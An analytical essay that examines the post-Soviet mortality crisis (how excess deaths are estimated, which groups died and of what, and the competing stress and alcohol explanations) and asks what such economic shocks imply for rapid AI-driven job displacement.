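# What the post-Soviet mortality crisis and other economic shocks imply for a rapid AI transition

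## The question, and how deaths from economic change are counted

Between 1989 and the early 1990s, the communist countries of Europe abandoned central planning and began to build market economies. Death rates in Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours then rose to levels rarely seen in peacetime, in what demographers call the post-Soviet mortality crisis. Poland, the Czech Republic and the rest of Central Europe changed systems at about the same time, but their rise in deaths was much smaller. Men's life expectancy had returned to its 1989 level by 1992 in most of these countries and by 1996 in Hungary, the slowest to recover. Cornia (2019), in *A theory of why potentially favourable political and economic changes may lead…*, compared the number of deaths in each later year to 2014 with the number in 1989 and added up the differences. By this measure, Russia had about 12 million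 more deaths than if the yearly number had stayed at its 1989 level, while five Central European countries together had about 750,000 fewer. The Russian figure isn't adjusted for an ageing population, and a fair adjustment lowers it by a few million, but the contrast is still enormous.

So the number of deaths caused by abrupt change can vary. One of Cornia's older cases is the Panama Canal. When a French company tried to dig it in the 1880s, some 20,000 workers died, many of them from malaria and yellow fever. After the United States took over the work, a public health team cleared out the mosquitoes first, and no comparable crisis followed.

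People concerned with AI study these cases because AI might displace many workers within a few years, and the early 1990s are among the best-documented times when workers across whole countries had to find new work quickly. Cornia also draws this connection. He thought new technology would probably move a great deal of labour between sectors and countries, causing personal stress and political turmoil if governments managed it badly. How much work AI will displace, and how fast, is uncertain. Russia also lost much more than jobs, including a stable currency and a government able to enforce its own laws, so its death toll can't be used as a forecast for AI. Researchers can still identify which parts of the shock killed people, and then ask whether AI displacement would include them.

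### Planned economies and the argument over speed

In a planned economy the state owned nearly all firms, and officials rather than customers decided what they made and what they charged. According to Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised both the Polish and the Russian governments, 90 per cent of Russian workers were in some kind of state enterprise when reform began in 1992 (*Shock Therapy in Poland*, 1994). In his account the planners had built far too much heavy and military industry and far too few shops, banks and restaurants. They also held prices so low that goods ran out. In Poland in 1989 farmers hoarded food rather than sell it at the official price, and people in the cities had good reason to fear hunger.

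Shock therapy meant freeing prices and trade, cutting public spending and privatising within a very short time. Poland began on 1 January 1990, when the government cut its deficit, tightened credit, steadied the currency and lifted price controls all at once. Monthly inflation fell from 54 per cent in October 1989 to around 4 per cent by the middle of 1990. Sachs thought the name misleading, because no sudden shock could make a poor country rich. He expected it to take about a year to repair the country's finances, about five to change to a market system, and one or two decades to rebuild industry. During the rebuilding, he expected workers in defunct plants to lose their jobs and living standards to drop sharply across whole regions, and he wanted social protection for the people affected.

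Reformers hurried partly because of inflation. Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, one of the politicians behind the sudden programme that stopped Bolivia's hyperinflation in 1985, compared inflation to a tiger in an interview for PBS's *Shock Therapy*. He said a government gets only one shot at it, because people stop believing a government they see moving slowly. The other reasons were political. Murrell (1993), in *What is Shock Therapy?*, opposed the approach but set out its logic fairly. Reformers believed that they had a brief window in which opponents were too disorganised to resist, and that piecemeal reform would give managers and officials time to regroup. They also believed that the parts of the old system depended on each other so heavily that changing one would achieve little.

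Sachs illustrated the political problem with a numerical example based on an idea from the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose 40 per cent of workers are skilled and certain to gain from reform. Of the other 60 per cent, who are unskilled, 45 in every hundred will gain and 55 will lose, but none of them can tell in advance which. Each unskilled worker faces worse than even odds and votes against, so the reform fails by 60 to 40 even though 67 per cent of workers would have gained (the 40, plus 27 of the other 60). If the government carries out the reform first and holds the vote afterwards, it wins by 67 to 33. The example counts winners and losers but not the size of their losses, which matters a good deal if some of the 33 per cent lose their health.

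Murrell objected that nobody knows how to build a market economy on a schedule. Laws and courts work only where habits and expectations support them, and those grow slowly. Managers keep behaving as they learned to under the old system, so a sudden withdrawal of subsidies may cause collapse before adjustment. He preferred to let new private firms grow beside the state sector and to reform the state firms later, with people and money from the new sector. China had done something like this with great success. Sachs replied that China was different because more than 70 per cent of its workers were in peasant farming in 1978 and only 18 per cent in state enterprises. It could leave the state firms alone and draw new workers from farming, whereas in Russia almost everyone already worked for the state.

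Ten years later, much of this argument had cooled. According to *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism Ten Years Down the Road*, both camps by then accepted the need to control inflation, and the remaining reforms could only be gradual. But the habit of sorting countries into fast and slow reformers remained, and those categories are too coarse to explain the pattern of deaths. Sachs classed Poland and the Czech Republic as radical and Hungary as gradualist, yet by Cornia's count all three had fewer deaths over the following 25 years than would be expected from their 1989 numbers. Sachs also put most of the former Soviet Union among the gradualists, whereas Cornia describes the whole former Soviet bloc as having reformed quickly. Russia was fast in some respects and slow in others. It privatised about 100,000 enterprises in two years, but prices were still rising by around 10 per cent a month in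 late 1994.

### Counting the deaths

The simplest measure is the crude death rate, the number of deaths per 1,000 people in a year. Russia's rate rose from 10.4 in 1986 to 15.7 in 1994 (Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021, *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*). Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected had an earlier rate or trend continued. Measured against the 1986 rate, Russia had 5.3 excess deaths per 1,000 people in 1994, or roughly 780,000 in a population of about 148 million.

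Nothing obliges anyone to start from 1986, though, and other starting points give quite different answers.

| Baseline | Expected rate in 1994, per 1,000 | Excess deaths in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 rate | 10.4 | about 780,000 |
| 1990 rate | 11.2 | about 670,000 |
| 1984 rate | 11.6 | about 610,000 |
| Rise of 1970–1984, continued to 1994 | 13.7 | about 300,000 |

Small choices also change the estimates. Rounding the 1990 rate down to 11 raises the second figure to about 700,000, and using the official Russian rate for 1994 (15.5 rather than 15.7) lowers every row by about 30,000.

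A 1986 baseline probably overstates the deaths caused by the economic collapse. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had begun a campaign against alcohol in 1985, and *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* attributes that year's drop in alcohol-related deaths directly to it. Some of these deaths would probably have returned once the campaign lapsed, even without the collapse. The bottom row errs in the other direction because it extends the trend from 1970 to 1984, which treats a slow decline in health as normal. The crude rate rose from 8.7 to 11.6 over that period, partly because the population was ageing and partly because the health of Soviet men was getting worse. If the baseline is a single year's rate, 1984 or 1990 seems more defensible than 1986.

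An ageing population can distort comparisons of death rates even when the baseline year is fair. If 5 in every 1,000 people under 65 die each year, and 60 in every 1,000 of those over 65, a country with a tenth of its population over 65 has a crude death rate of 10.5 per 1,000. If that share grows to 15 per cent, the crude rate rises by about a quarter, to 13.25, even though people of any given age are no more likely to die. Age-adjusted mortality corrects for this and would not change in this example. Statisticians calculate it by applying the death rate at each age to one fixed age structure and adding up the results, which makes years and places comparable.

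*Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (2026) puts the age-adjusted rate of premature death among Russian men at 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 and 1,875 in 1994, an increase of more than two thirds. Russia registered about 718,000 more deaths in 1994 than in 1989. Population ageing accounts for roughly a fifth of that increase, some 150,000 deaths, and higher death rates account for the remaining 570,000 or so. That last figure is probably the best short answer to the question in the table.

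Life expectancy at birth also avoids the ageing problem. It is the average number of years newborns would live if the death rates of a given year held throughout their lives. Brainerd (2021), in *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union*, reports that it fell for Russian men from 63.4 years in 1991 to 57.4 in 1994. The 1994 figure summarises how dangerous that year was. It doesn't predict how long boys born then will live, because death rates have changed since, and by 2019 the figure for men was 68.2. A death in early or middle life lowers life expectancy more than a death in old age, whereas a total of excess deaths counts them equally. Brainerd's figures show that the death rate of men aged 40 to 44 rose by 116 per cent between 1989 and 1994, against 15 per cent for men aged 80 to 84.

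Over longer periods, whether there appears to be a crisis at all can depend on the measure used. Overall life expectancy in Russia was 70.2 years in 2012, slightly higher than the 69.7 of 1989. Yet Russia registered about 320,000 more deaths in 2012 than in 1989, and a measure that uses the 1989 count as a fixed baseline treats them all as excess. Cornia knew of this problem but lacked age-adjusted rates for all 21 countries in his comparison. From the growing ratio of old people to people of working age, he estimated that higher death rates accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the region's excess. If that share held for Russia, its 12 million excess deaths would fall to roughly 8.5 to 10 million. The same correction makes Central Europe's record look better, since the Czech Republic, for example, aged faster than Russia and its deaths still fell.

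This is why published totals for the same crisis differ so much. Azarova and colleagues cite an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, of 3.26 million excess deaths in Eastern Europe from 1990 to 1999. Using the 1989 death count as the baseline gives about 4.2 million for Russia alone over the same ten years, so the two figures presumably rest on different baselines. Estimates differ much less when the baseline is recent and accounts for age. *COVID-19 and excess mortality in Russia* estimates 1.03 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, and the Russian statistical office's projection from 2019 implies 1.01 million.

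### What killed people, and what lay behind it

A death certificate records a heart attack, a poisoning or a suicide, but heavy drinking may have led to it. Here, a proximate cause is one that kills directly, as heavy drinking can, and an upstream cause is one that brings about the proximate cause, such as job loss or cheap vodka. Azarova and colleagues call upstream causes the "causes of causes", a phrase borrowed from the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. On their reading of the research, almost everyone agrees that dangerous drinking was a crucial proximate cause of the Russian deaths. Researchers disagree about whether the drinking was caused by the end of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, the falling price of vodka, the stress of losing one's place in society, or the way the government sold off its factories.

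Much confusion comes from treating evidence about the immediate cause of a death as if it settled the underlying cause, or the reverse. Finding alcohol in the blood of a dead man of 45 shows how he died, but not whether he drank because vodka had become cheap or because his factory had stopped paying him. Both could easily have contributed. The difference matters for AI because office workers displaced elsewhere won't necessarily face the cheap vodka of Moscow in 1992, but the effects of losing a job and an income might well carry over to them.

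### Effects on a person, a place and a country

Economic change can also harm people who don't lose their jobs. A worker who loses a job may fall ill or start to drink, and researchers can look for this by comparing people who lost jobs with similar people who kept them. But when a large plant closes, local shops lose customers, the town loses tax revenue, and people who still have jobs begin to fear losing them. Comparing dismissed and retained workers in the same town misses whatever harm the two groups share. It can also count harm in the wrong group, if a dismissed worker takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone the study treats as unaffected.

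To catch these wider effects, researchers compare whole places: towns where many factories closed with towns where few did, or regions hit hard with regions hit lightly. Azarova and colleagues, for example, re-ran an earlier analysis of Russian regions whose basic form is

death rate = a constant for each region + a constant for each year + (the region's drinking before 1985 × an effect that varies by year) + error.

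The constant for each region accounts for lasting differences, such as an older population or a harsher climate. The constant for each year accounts for anything that changes every region's death rate by the same amount. Including the year constants is sensible when the aim is to learn whether harder-drinking regions fared worse, but they also remove any effect of the economic shock that was the same in every region.

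In an invented example, two regions both start at 11 deaths per 1,000. One loses most of its factories and its death rate rises to 16. The other loses few and its rate rises to 15. A comparison of this kind attributes 1 extra death per 1,000 to the factory closures and leaves the other 4, common to both regions, in the constant for the year. Those 4 might have come from hyperinflation, the breakdown of policing, or a nationwide fear of unemployment that the closures themselves had set off. The method cannot distinguish these causes. The estimate would still be 1 per 1,000 if the shared rise had been zero or 10, so a small local effect is compatible with a very large national one.

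Comparing countries can capture effects shared across a whole country, but there are few countries and they differ in almost everything. Brainerd adds that in Russia the economy, the political system and social life all changed at once, and that the main household survey has usable data only from 1994, after the worst of the rise in mortality. After three decades of research, she still describes the underlying causes as partially understood at best.

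The same limitation would matter for AI, because software can reach every region of a country in the same year, which factory closures seldom do. Estimates that compare one town with another would leave out effects common to all of them, such as changes in public finances or in a displaced worker's chances of finding a job by moving.

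## Russia, 1987 to 2005: who died, and what had collapsed

Russian life expectancy reached about 70 years in 1987, two years into Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol. It fell slightly over the next few years, then faster than it ever had in an industrial country in peacetime. The table gives life expectancy at birth to the nearest half year because published series differ by a few tenths of a year.

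| Year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 65 | 74.5 |
| 1989 | 64 | 74.5 |
| 1994 | 57.5 | 71 |
| 1998 | 61 | 73 |
| 2003 | 58.5 | 72 |
| 2005 | 59 | 72.5 |

Brainerd and Cutler (2005), in *Autopsy on an Empire*, report that Russian life expectancy fell by 6.6 years for men and 3.3 for women between 1989 and 1994. They note that the United States had needed thirty years to gain as much. Azarova and colleagues give a fall of nearly five years for both sexes together. That looks slightly low, since Walberg, McKee and colleagues (1998), in *Economic change, crime, and mortality crisis in Russia*, report a fall of more than five years for 1990 to 1994 alone. Men in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus lost between 3.3 and 4.6 years of life expectancy.

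By 1998 Russian men had regained more than half of the life expectancy they had lost. In August of that year the government devalued the rouble and defaulted on its debt, and death rates began to climb again. *Russian mortality trends for 1991-2001* (Men, Brennan and colleagues, 2003) found that among people aged 35 to 69, death rates in 2001 were 21 per cent higher than in 1998 for men and 15 per cent higher for women. The turning point for the country as a whole came in 2003, but *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) found that life expectancy kept falling until 2005 in some regions. The crude death rate was higher in 2003 than in 1994 (16.4 per 1,000 compared with 15.7), even though life expectancy was slightly better, because the population had aged.

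### Two death tolls that don't fit together

Two totals for these deaths circulate widely. UNICEF's is 3.26 million for Eastern Europe from 1990 to 1999. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) opens with the other, 7 million for the post-Soviet states from 1990 to 1995, including 4 million in Russia. The second total is more than twice as large, though it covers a shorter period.

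UNICEF's figure comes from *A decade of transition* (2001), which covers 27 countries, including the whole former Soviet Union, so "Eastern Europe" is a loose label for it. UNICEF's reports in this series use 1989 as their benchmark, but UNICEF can't have measured this figure against the number of deaths in 1989, because that would give a higher total for Russia alone. UNICEF presumably either calculated expected deaths from 1989 death rates, which removes the effect of population growth and perhaps of ageing, or subtracted the lives saved in countries where deaths fell.

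The 7 million is harder to trace. The 2017 paper cites Men and colleagues as its source, but their article doesn't contain that figure. It covers only Russia, and only deaths between the ages of 15 and 69 from 1992 to 2001. Men and colleagues calculated that if death rates had stayed at their 1991 level, about 2.1 million of these men and 0.6 million of these women would have survived, or nearly 2.8 million people. If death rates had instead fallen by about 3 per cent a year, as they did in the Czech Republic, another 1.3 million would have survived, for a total of 4.0 million.

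That second total is probably the origin of "4 million in Russia alone". If so, the figure covers different years and counts as excess every death that Russia would have avoided by improving as fast as the Czechs. The article has no figure corresponding to the 7 million. *Mortality in Transition* (2016), the protocol for the same research project, gives 7 million for all "post-communist countries" in the early 1990s, a much bigger area than the post-Soviet states.

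*Population crisis and rising mortality in transitional Russia* (2000) estimates that Russia had about 2 million additional deaths from 1990 to 1995, which fits the death records. Cornia (2022), in *Transition, Recession and Mortality Crisis in the Former Soviet Bloc*, counts roughly 1.6 million up to 1994, relative to the number of deaths in 1989. A total of 4 million by the end of 1995 isn't believable, because it would require 2.4 million excess deaths in 1995 alone, and Russia had only about 2.3 million deaths from all causes in 1994, the worst year. For the former Soviet bloc as a whole, UNU-WIDER's *The Mortality Crisis in Transitional Economies* gives about 3 million for 1989 to 1996. These estimates are a better guide to the early 1990s than the figure of 7 million.

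### Who died, and of what

Economic crises usually kill infants and old people first, but in Russia infant and child mortality fell through the 1990s. According to Brainerd and Cutler, the death rate of men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74 per cent between 1989 and 1994, while the rate for men aged 75 to 84 rose by only 14 per cent. The rate for women aged 35 to 44 rose by 59 per cent, but from a much lower level, so far fewer of them died. Tamara Men and colleagues found 2.8 million more deaths than there would have been at 1991 rates, and more than three quarters of these were among men.

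The less educated suffered far more than graduates. Cornia cites estimates by the demographer Vladimir Shkolnikov and colleagues that in 1988 a 40-year-old Russian with a high level of education could expect to live 5.1 years longer than one with a low level. By 1998 the gap had grown to 10.2 years, while in the Czech Republic it hardly changed. Brainerd and Cutler found a similar pattern in a household survey covering 1995 to 2001. Each year, 1.86 per cent of people aged 30 to 55 with only primary schooling died, against 0.23 per cent of those with higher education. That eightfold difference probably overstates the effect of schooling, since few Russians of that age had left school so early and some of them must have been ill or badly off to begin with.

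Rural Russians had long died younger than people in towns, but the gap in life expectancy shrank from 2.4 years in 1992 to 0.8 in 1994 because urban death rates rose faster.

Heart and circulatory disease accounted for 42 per cent of the rise in male death rates between 1989 and 1994. About another third came from external causes, which include accidents, suicide, homicide, and poisoning by alcohol or other substances. Among women, the external share was closer to a fifth. Even before the crisis, in 1989, external causes killed 200 of every 100,000 Russian men, over three times the European Union average, and by 1994 that rate had almost doubled. External causes were the main cause among young adults, while circulatory disease was the main cause in middle age.

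The rise in heart deaths is surprising because doctors usually attribute heart disease to decades of smoking, diet and high blood pressure, none of which can change a country's death rate in two years. Whatever drove the rise must have acted quickly, perhaps on hearts already in poor condition. Binge drinking can do this, and acute stress possibly can too.

Men and colleagues also found that deaths from circulatory disease and external causes rose until 1994, fell until 1998 and then rose again. Between 1998 and 2001, the death rate from alcohol poisoning among men aged 35 to 69 rose from 58 to 90 per 100,000, the largest increase of any external cause. Because the same causes of death increased both times, the two rises probably had much the same origin. Cancer deaths hardly followed this pattern. After 1998 they were flat among women and fell slightly among men.

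### Explanations that the pattern rules out

Cancer deaths provide a check on the records. They did not rise along with the rest, as they would have if officials had suddenly begun to register deaths they used to miss, or had undercounted the living population. Cornia adds that statistical offices in many newly independent countries recorded the same changes and are unlikely to have coordinated a falsification. The World Health Organization regards Russian death registration as complete. Doubts remain about the reported ages of the very old, but people over 80 contributed little to the rise in mortality.

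Hunger does not explain the deaths either, for similar reasons. A famine would have killed children and the elderly. Soviet diets had been ample in calories, if not especially healthy, and people who could no longer afford meat switched to cheaper food. Cornia cites a study that found that starvation caused 25 of the almost 800,000 deaths in Ukraine in 1995.

Pollution was falling because the factories that caused it were closing or running below capacity. Russian emissions of air pollutants fell from 34 million tonnes in 1990 to 21 million in 1995–96. Deaths from lung disease also mostly declined in the first years of the crisis, although pneumonia deaths rose after 1998.

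Another theory, that the famine and war of the 1930s and 1940s left whole generations frail, seems to explain little of the rise in deaths. Russians born in 1942 to 1944 had a 16 per cent higher risk of dying in the 1990s than people born just before or after them. But death rates for men in their forties and fifties rose by more than 75 per cent in three years, and the age group with the largest increase was born around 1950, after the worst of the famine and war.

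Worse health care is harder to dismiss as a cause. Spending per person fell by 15 to 30 per cent in Russia, Ukraine, Latvia and Lithuania in the first years of transition. Vaccination programmes broke down for a time, diphtheria came back, and more hospital patients died of curable diseases. But infectious diseases started from such low levels that they added few deaths to the total. A failing health service should also have raised death rates among newborn babies, but those rates fell, and it can't explain the rise in murders. Brainerd and Cutler found no sign that health care played a major part. Worse care may have made some otherwise survivable heart attacks and injuries fatal, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

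### What had collapsed

Official figures show Russian output falling by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. Brainerd and Cutler think the true decline was smaller, but it was still among the deepest any large country has had in peacetime. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which made most savings worthless. Average real wages fell by roughly a third that year, though this somewhat overstates the loss, because shops in 1991 were half-empty and people could buy little with their wages. The currency crisis of 1998 wiped out many of the savings people had rebuilt.

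The state weakened along with the economy. The government was slow to develop a tax system suited to private firms, which Cornia considers one reason for the 1998 default. Low revenue left less for hospitals, police and pensions. Across the former communist countries, the crime rate tripled between 1989 and 1996. In Russia, the murder rate among men aged 35 to 39 more than tripled between 1989 and 1993. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes a temporary collapse of law and order on the streets.

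Large Soviet enterprises also ran housing, clinics, canteens, kindergartens and holiday homes for their workers. In a mono-industrial town, where one plant dominated employment, that plant supplied much of what a family needed. Azarova and colleagues explain that privatised firms gave up these services. Town councils were supposed to take them over, but their budgets depended heavily on the same plant, and many could not afford to run the services properly. A family could therefore lose its income, doctor and childcare when a single firm got into trouble.

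Despite all this, the unemployment rate was only about 5 per cent in 1992 and about 8 per cent in 1994. Soviet managers had kept more workers than they needed, and many went on doing so after the money ran out. They cut hours, sent people on unpaid leave or paid them months late, and by 1998 most employees were owed back wages. Workers often stayed because leaving could mean losing a flat or a nursery place. These workers counted as employed even though they had little income and didn't know whether they would still have a job the next month.

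Azarova and colleagues think that keeping workers employed probably prevented some deaths, because even a nominal job gave people minimal security and a sense of control over their lives. That seems plausible, but keeping them employed also meant that the unemployment rate gave very little warning of what was happening. The same could be true of AI if employers respond mainly by cutting hours, pay and hiring.

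### The case for stress, and its gaps

Cornia attributes the deaths to psychosocial stress, the strain of facing demands that people feel unable to meet. In his account, acute stress kills in two ways. It raises blood pressure and makes blood clot more easily, which can bring on a heart attack or stroke, and it drives people to drink, which causes accidents, poisonings and violence. He traces this stress to unexpected job loss, rapid job turnover, divorce, forced migration, and a sudden rise in inequality, which people resented because many of the new rich had acquired state property through connections.

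The account fits the pattern of deaths well. Working-age men with little schooling had the most to lose when industrial jobs disappeared and the fewest ways to find other work. Infants were too young to worry about unemployment, and most old people had retired. Cornia suggests that women coped better because they had more varied activities and relationships to fall back on.

Walberg and colleagues tried to separate the effects of stress from those of poverty by comparing 52 regions of European Russia. They reasoned that if poverty was responsible, life expectancy should have fallen most where incomes fell most, and if the pace of change was responsible, where employment was most disrupted. They measured disruption by labour turnover, which is the number of jobs gained plus the number lost in medium and large firms in 1993 and 1994, as a percentage of average employment in those firms.

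Labour turnover was the best single predictor of how far life expectancy fell in a region. Life expectancy fell most in the regions that had been richest in 1990, even though their incomes had held up better than elsewhere. Turnover, the rise in recorded crime and average income together accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation between regions. Walberg and colleagues used crime as a rough measure of the breakdown of social cohesion. When they left it out, income inequality entered the model in its place.

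This is strong evidence against simple impoverishment as the explanation, but much weaker evidence for stress. As in any comparison of regions, the 56 per cent leaves out the losses that all of them shared. Men lost 8.6 years of life expectancy in the worst-hit quarter of regions, but still lost 5.0 in the least affected quarter, and the regression explains only part of this 3.6-year gap. Accidents accounted for almost half of the gap, and conditions directly related to alcohol for nearly another quarter.

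The measure of turnover counts new jobs as disruption along with lost ones, and it omits small firms and informal work, where many people went. Turnover was high in the big industrial cities, which differed from the countryside in many other ways. Crime in 1990, before the reforms, could by itself account for 40 per cent of the variation in labour turnover in 1994, so both may reflect regional conditions that predated the reforms. Walberg and colleagues also left out drinking because they had no reliable regional figures for it.

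The evidence on divorce is open to similar doubts. Russia went from 42 divorces per 100 marriages to 73 in 2003, and divorced people were almost three times as likely as married people to be murdered. But heavy drinking leads to both divorce and death, and the ratio also rises when fewer couples marry. Cornia concedes that even large yearly changes in divorce only slowly alter the share of people living alone, so divorce can't explain much of the jump in deaths from 1992 to 1994. At least nine million people moved within or between the former Soviet republics after 1989, many of them fleeing conflict or looking for work. Migrants generally have a higher risk of death, but Cornia doesn't estimate how many of the extra deaths were among them.

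The rise in inequality does match the differences in mortality between countries. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (equal incomes) to 100 (one person has all the income), inequality rose by 10 to 20 points in the former Soviet Union and south-eastern Europe and by only 4 to 6 in Central Europe. But the countries where it rose most also had the deepest recessions and the weakest governments, and it's hard to separate the effects of the three by comparing only about twenty countries.

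The recovery of 1994 to 1998 is a more serious difficulty. Men regained almost four years of life expectancy while unemployment rose past 10 per cent and wage arrears worsened. Vlassov, a doctor in Saratov who replied to Walberg and colleagues, pointed out that deaths had fallen after 1994 even though the reforms had not succeeded. Across the former communist countries, Brainerd and Cutler found a correlation of −0.60 between economic growth and the change in male death rates from 1989 to 1994, meaning that deaths tended to rise more where economies shrank more. From 1994 to 2000, the correlation was only −0.13.

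Supporters of the stress account can reply that unexpected changes harm people most. On this view, Russians had learned to live with late wages and high prices by 1996, and then the crash of 1998 surprised them again. This may well be right, but unless someone measured stress at the time, the same explanation could be fitted afterwards to almost any pattern of deaths.

Brainerd and Cutler came closest to doing so, using survey data that included people's outlook for the future. They concluded that alcohol and stress linked to a poor outlook mattered about equally, and that the two together left a large part of the rise unexplained. Popov (2009), in *Mortality Crisis in Russia Revisited*, compared Russian regions and attributed most of the rise to stress. Cornia accepts that alcohol was associated with 27 to 40 per cent of the rise in male deaths, and infers that the main cause must be something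 else, which he takes to be stress. This goes further than the evidence allows. On his own account, stress kills partly by making people drink, so the two causes overlap, and the deaths that alcohol doesn't explain could have some other cause altogether. The evidence better supports Brainerd and Cutler's decision to leave part of the rise unexplained.

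## Alcohol control in Russia: the 1985 campaign and the recovery after 2005

There is strong evidence that heavy drinking was the immediate cause of many Russian deaths, because several research teams asked Russians about their drinking and then recorded who died. It is harder to determine why drinking killed so many more people after 1991.

### How dangerous the drinking was

*Alcohol and mortality in Russia* (Zaridze, Lewington and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest of these studies. Between 1999 and 2008, local doctors visited homes in three industrial cities of western Siberia and asked 200,000 adults how much vodka they drank. The researchers then followed these adults through death records until 2010. They excluded anyone who was already ill, since illness changes how people drink, and this left about 151,000 people. Almost all the heavy drinkers were men who smoked, so the main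 comparison covers 57,361 male smokers.

| Half-litre bottles of vodka a week | Risk of dying between 35 and 54 | Risk of dying between 55 and 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 20% | 54% |
| 3 or more | 35% | 64% |

The study ran for less than twenty years, so the researchers calculated a man's 20-year risk of death from the yearly death rates they observed. Among smokers aged 35 to 54 who drank three or more bottles a week, about 21 in every 1,000 died each year. At that rate, 35 per cent of 35-year-olds would be dead by 55. The figures take account of differences in age, education, city and the number of cigarettes smoked.

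Steady heavy drinking is probably even more dangerous than this. The doctors happened to interview some of the men twice, about three years apart. Of the 321 who first reported drinking three or more bottles a week, only 41 did so again, and 185 now reported less than one. So the heaviest group must have included many men who drank heavily only some of the time.

About half of the extra deaths among heavy drinkers came from accidents, violence and other external causes. Most of the rest were recorded as acute heart disease other than a heart attack, a category that Russian doctors use often and British doctors rarely. Autopsies found high blood alcohol levels in many people in this category. Some of the sudden rise in heart deaths in the early 1990s may therefore have been alcohol deaths recorded as heart disease.

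In Izhevsk, an industrial city west of the Urals, researchers compared the drinking of men who had died aged 25 to 54 with that of living men of the same age, and attributed 43 per cent of the deaths to hazardous drinking. But a widow may describe her husband's drinking differently once it seems to have killed him. Tomkins, Collier and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *Hazardous Alcohol Consumption Is a Major Factor in Male Premature Mortality* by following 2,000 living men, most of them from the first study's comparison group. Interviewers asked the men's wives or partners about hangovers, nights when the men slept in their clothes because they were drunk, and *zapoi*, a bout of two or more days of continuous drunkenness. They also asked whether the men drank medicinal tinctures and similar products, which were the cheapest alcohol available.

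Over about four years, 113 of the men died. Hazardous drinkers died at 3.4 times the rate of other men, after adjustment for age, smoking and education. Men who drank tinctures and similar products died at 4.8 times the rate of ordinary drinkers. On these figures, hazardous drinking accounted for 26 per cent of all deaths, and for 37 per cent of those in the first two years. With so few deaths, the higher early share could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if recent binges cause many of the deaths.

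Estimates of alcohol's total share of deaths vary widely. Zaridze's group had earlier asked relatives about some 50,000 people who had died in the same Siberian cities, mostly in the 1990s, and attributed 59 per cent of deaths among men aged 15 to 54 to alcohol. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* puts the share at 34 per cent for men aged 15 to 49. It suggests that people in the Siberian cities may drink more heavily than other Russians, and that the earlier study greatly overstated the effect of alcohol on injuries.

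Comparisons between individuals can't show that drinking increased in 1992, so researchers need national figures. *The association between alcohol use, alcohol use disorders and tuberculosis (TB)* cites estimates that Russians drank 14.2 litres of pure alcohol per head in 1984, 10.7 in 1987 and 14.5 in 1993, including moonshine. Such estimates rest partly on alcohol-related deaths, so using them to explain deaths is somewhat circular. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* instead uses fatal alcohol poisonings as an indicator of dangerous drinking. From 1984 to 2003, yearly changes in poisoning deaths and in men's life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95. Poisonings were less than 2 per cent of deaths, far too few to explain the changes in life expectancy by themselves, so other causes of death must have risen and fallen with them.

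### What the campaign did

Gorbachev's campaign suddenly made alcohol scarce. *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* reports that the government cut production, reduced the number of outlets and raised prices by 25 per cent in 1985 alone. Grigoriev and Andreev (2015), in *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia*, add that the authorities limited alcohol sales to between 2 and 7 p.m., rationed vodka to as little as one bottle per adult a month, and banned drinking in public places. Official sales fell by as much as two thirds. Russians distilled more at home, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

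Russian men gained about three years of life expectancy between 1984 and 1987. Lower death rates between the ages of 20 and 64 accounted for more than four fifths of this gain, with the largest part coming from fewer deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide. Men's age-adjusted death rate from circulatory disease also fell by 9 per cent, while total alcohol consumption in the Soviet Union fell by about 25 per cent.

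*Contribution of alcohol in accident related mortality in Belarus* separates accident victims who had alcohol in their blood from those who were sober. During the campaign, deaths in the first group fell by 37.9 per cent, while deaths in the second barely changed. This makes it unlikely that the gain came from a new mood of hope, which some people have credited because Gorbachev was also relaxing political controls, since hope should have protected sober people as well.

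According to Medical Xpress (2011), the campaign ended in 1988 because it was unpopular and cost the state revenue. Alcohol stayed scarce and expensive for a while because state producers needed time to restart. In 1991 Russia abolished the state monopoly on alcohol, and kiosks selling cheap drink spread through the cities as the economy collapsed.

### Did the end of the campaign cause the crisis?

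Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013) argue that the end of the anti-alcohol campaign caused much of the rise in deaths that looks like a result of the transition to capitalism. Russia's age-adjusted death rate had climbed steadily from 1960 to 1984. The campaign pushed it well below that trend, and it returned to the trend when the campaign ended. Some of the heaviest drinkers had also survived only because alcohol was hard to get, and they died once it was easy to get again.

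To test this, they collected archive records for Russia's regions from 1970 to 2000. If the campaign against alcohol affected mortality, deaths should have fallen most where people drank most, then risen most in the same places after it ended. They therefore compared regions as described earlier, with a constant for each region and each year. Regions that had drunk more before 1985 had a larger fall in deaths during the campaign and a larger rise in the 1990s, particularly from circulatory disease, violence, accidents and alcohol poisoning. The result held when they accounted for regional output, employment and the share of manufacturing jobs in private firms.

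Death rates in other countries mostly fit the alcohol explanation too. In the Baltic states and the western Soviet republics, deaths fell in the late 1980s and then surged, as in Russia. The pattern was weaker in republics with large Muslim populations, where people drank less. It was quite different in Poland, Hungary and the Czech and Slovak republics, which had no such anti-alcohol campaign.

*The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* estimates that the 1985 campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. The working paper version attributes between 32 and 49 per cent of the later mortality crisis to the campaign's end. The published article attributes "a large share" of the crisis to it, without giving a percentage.

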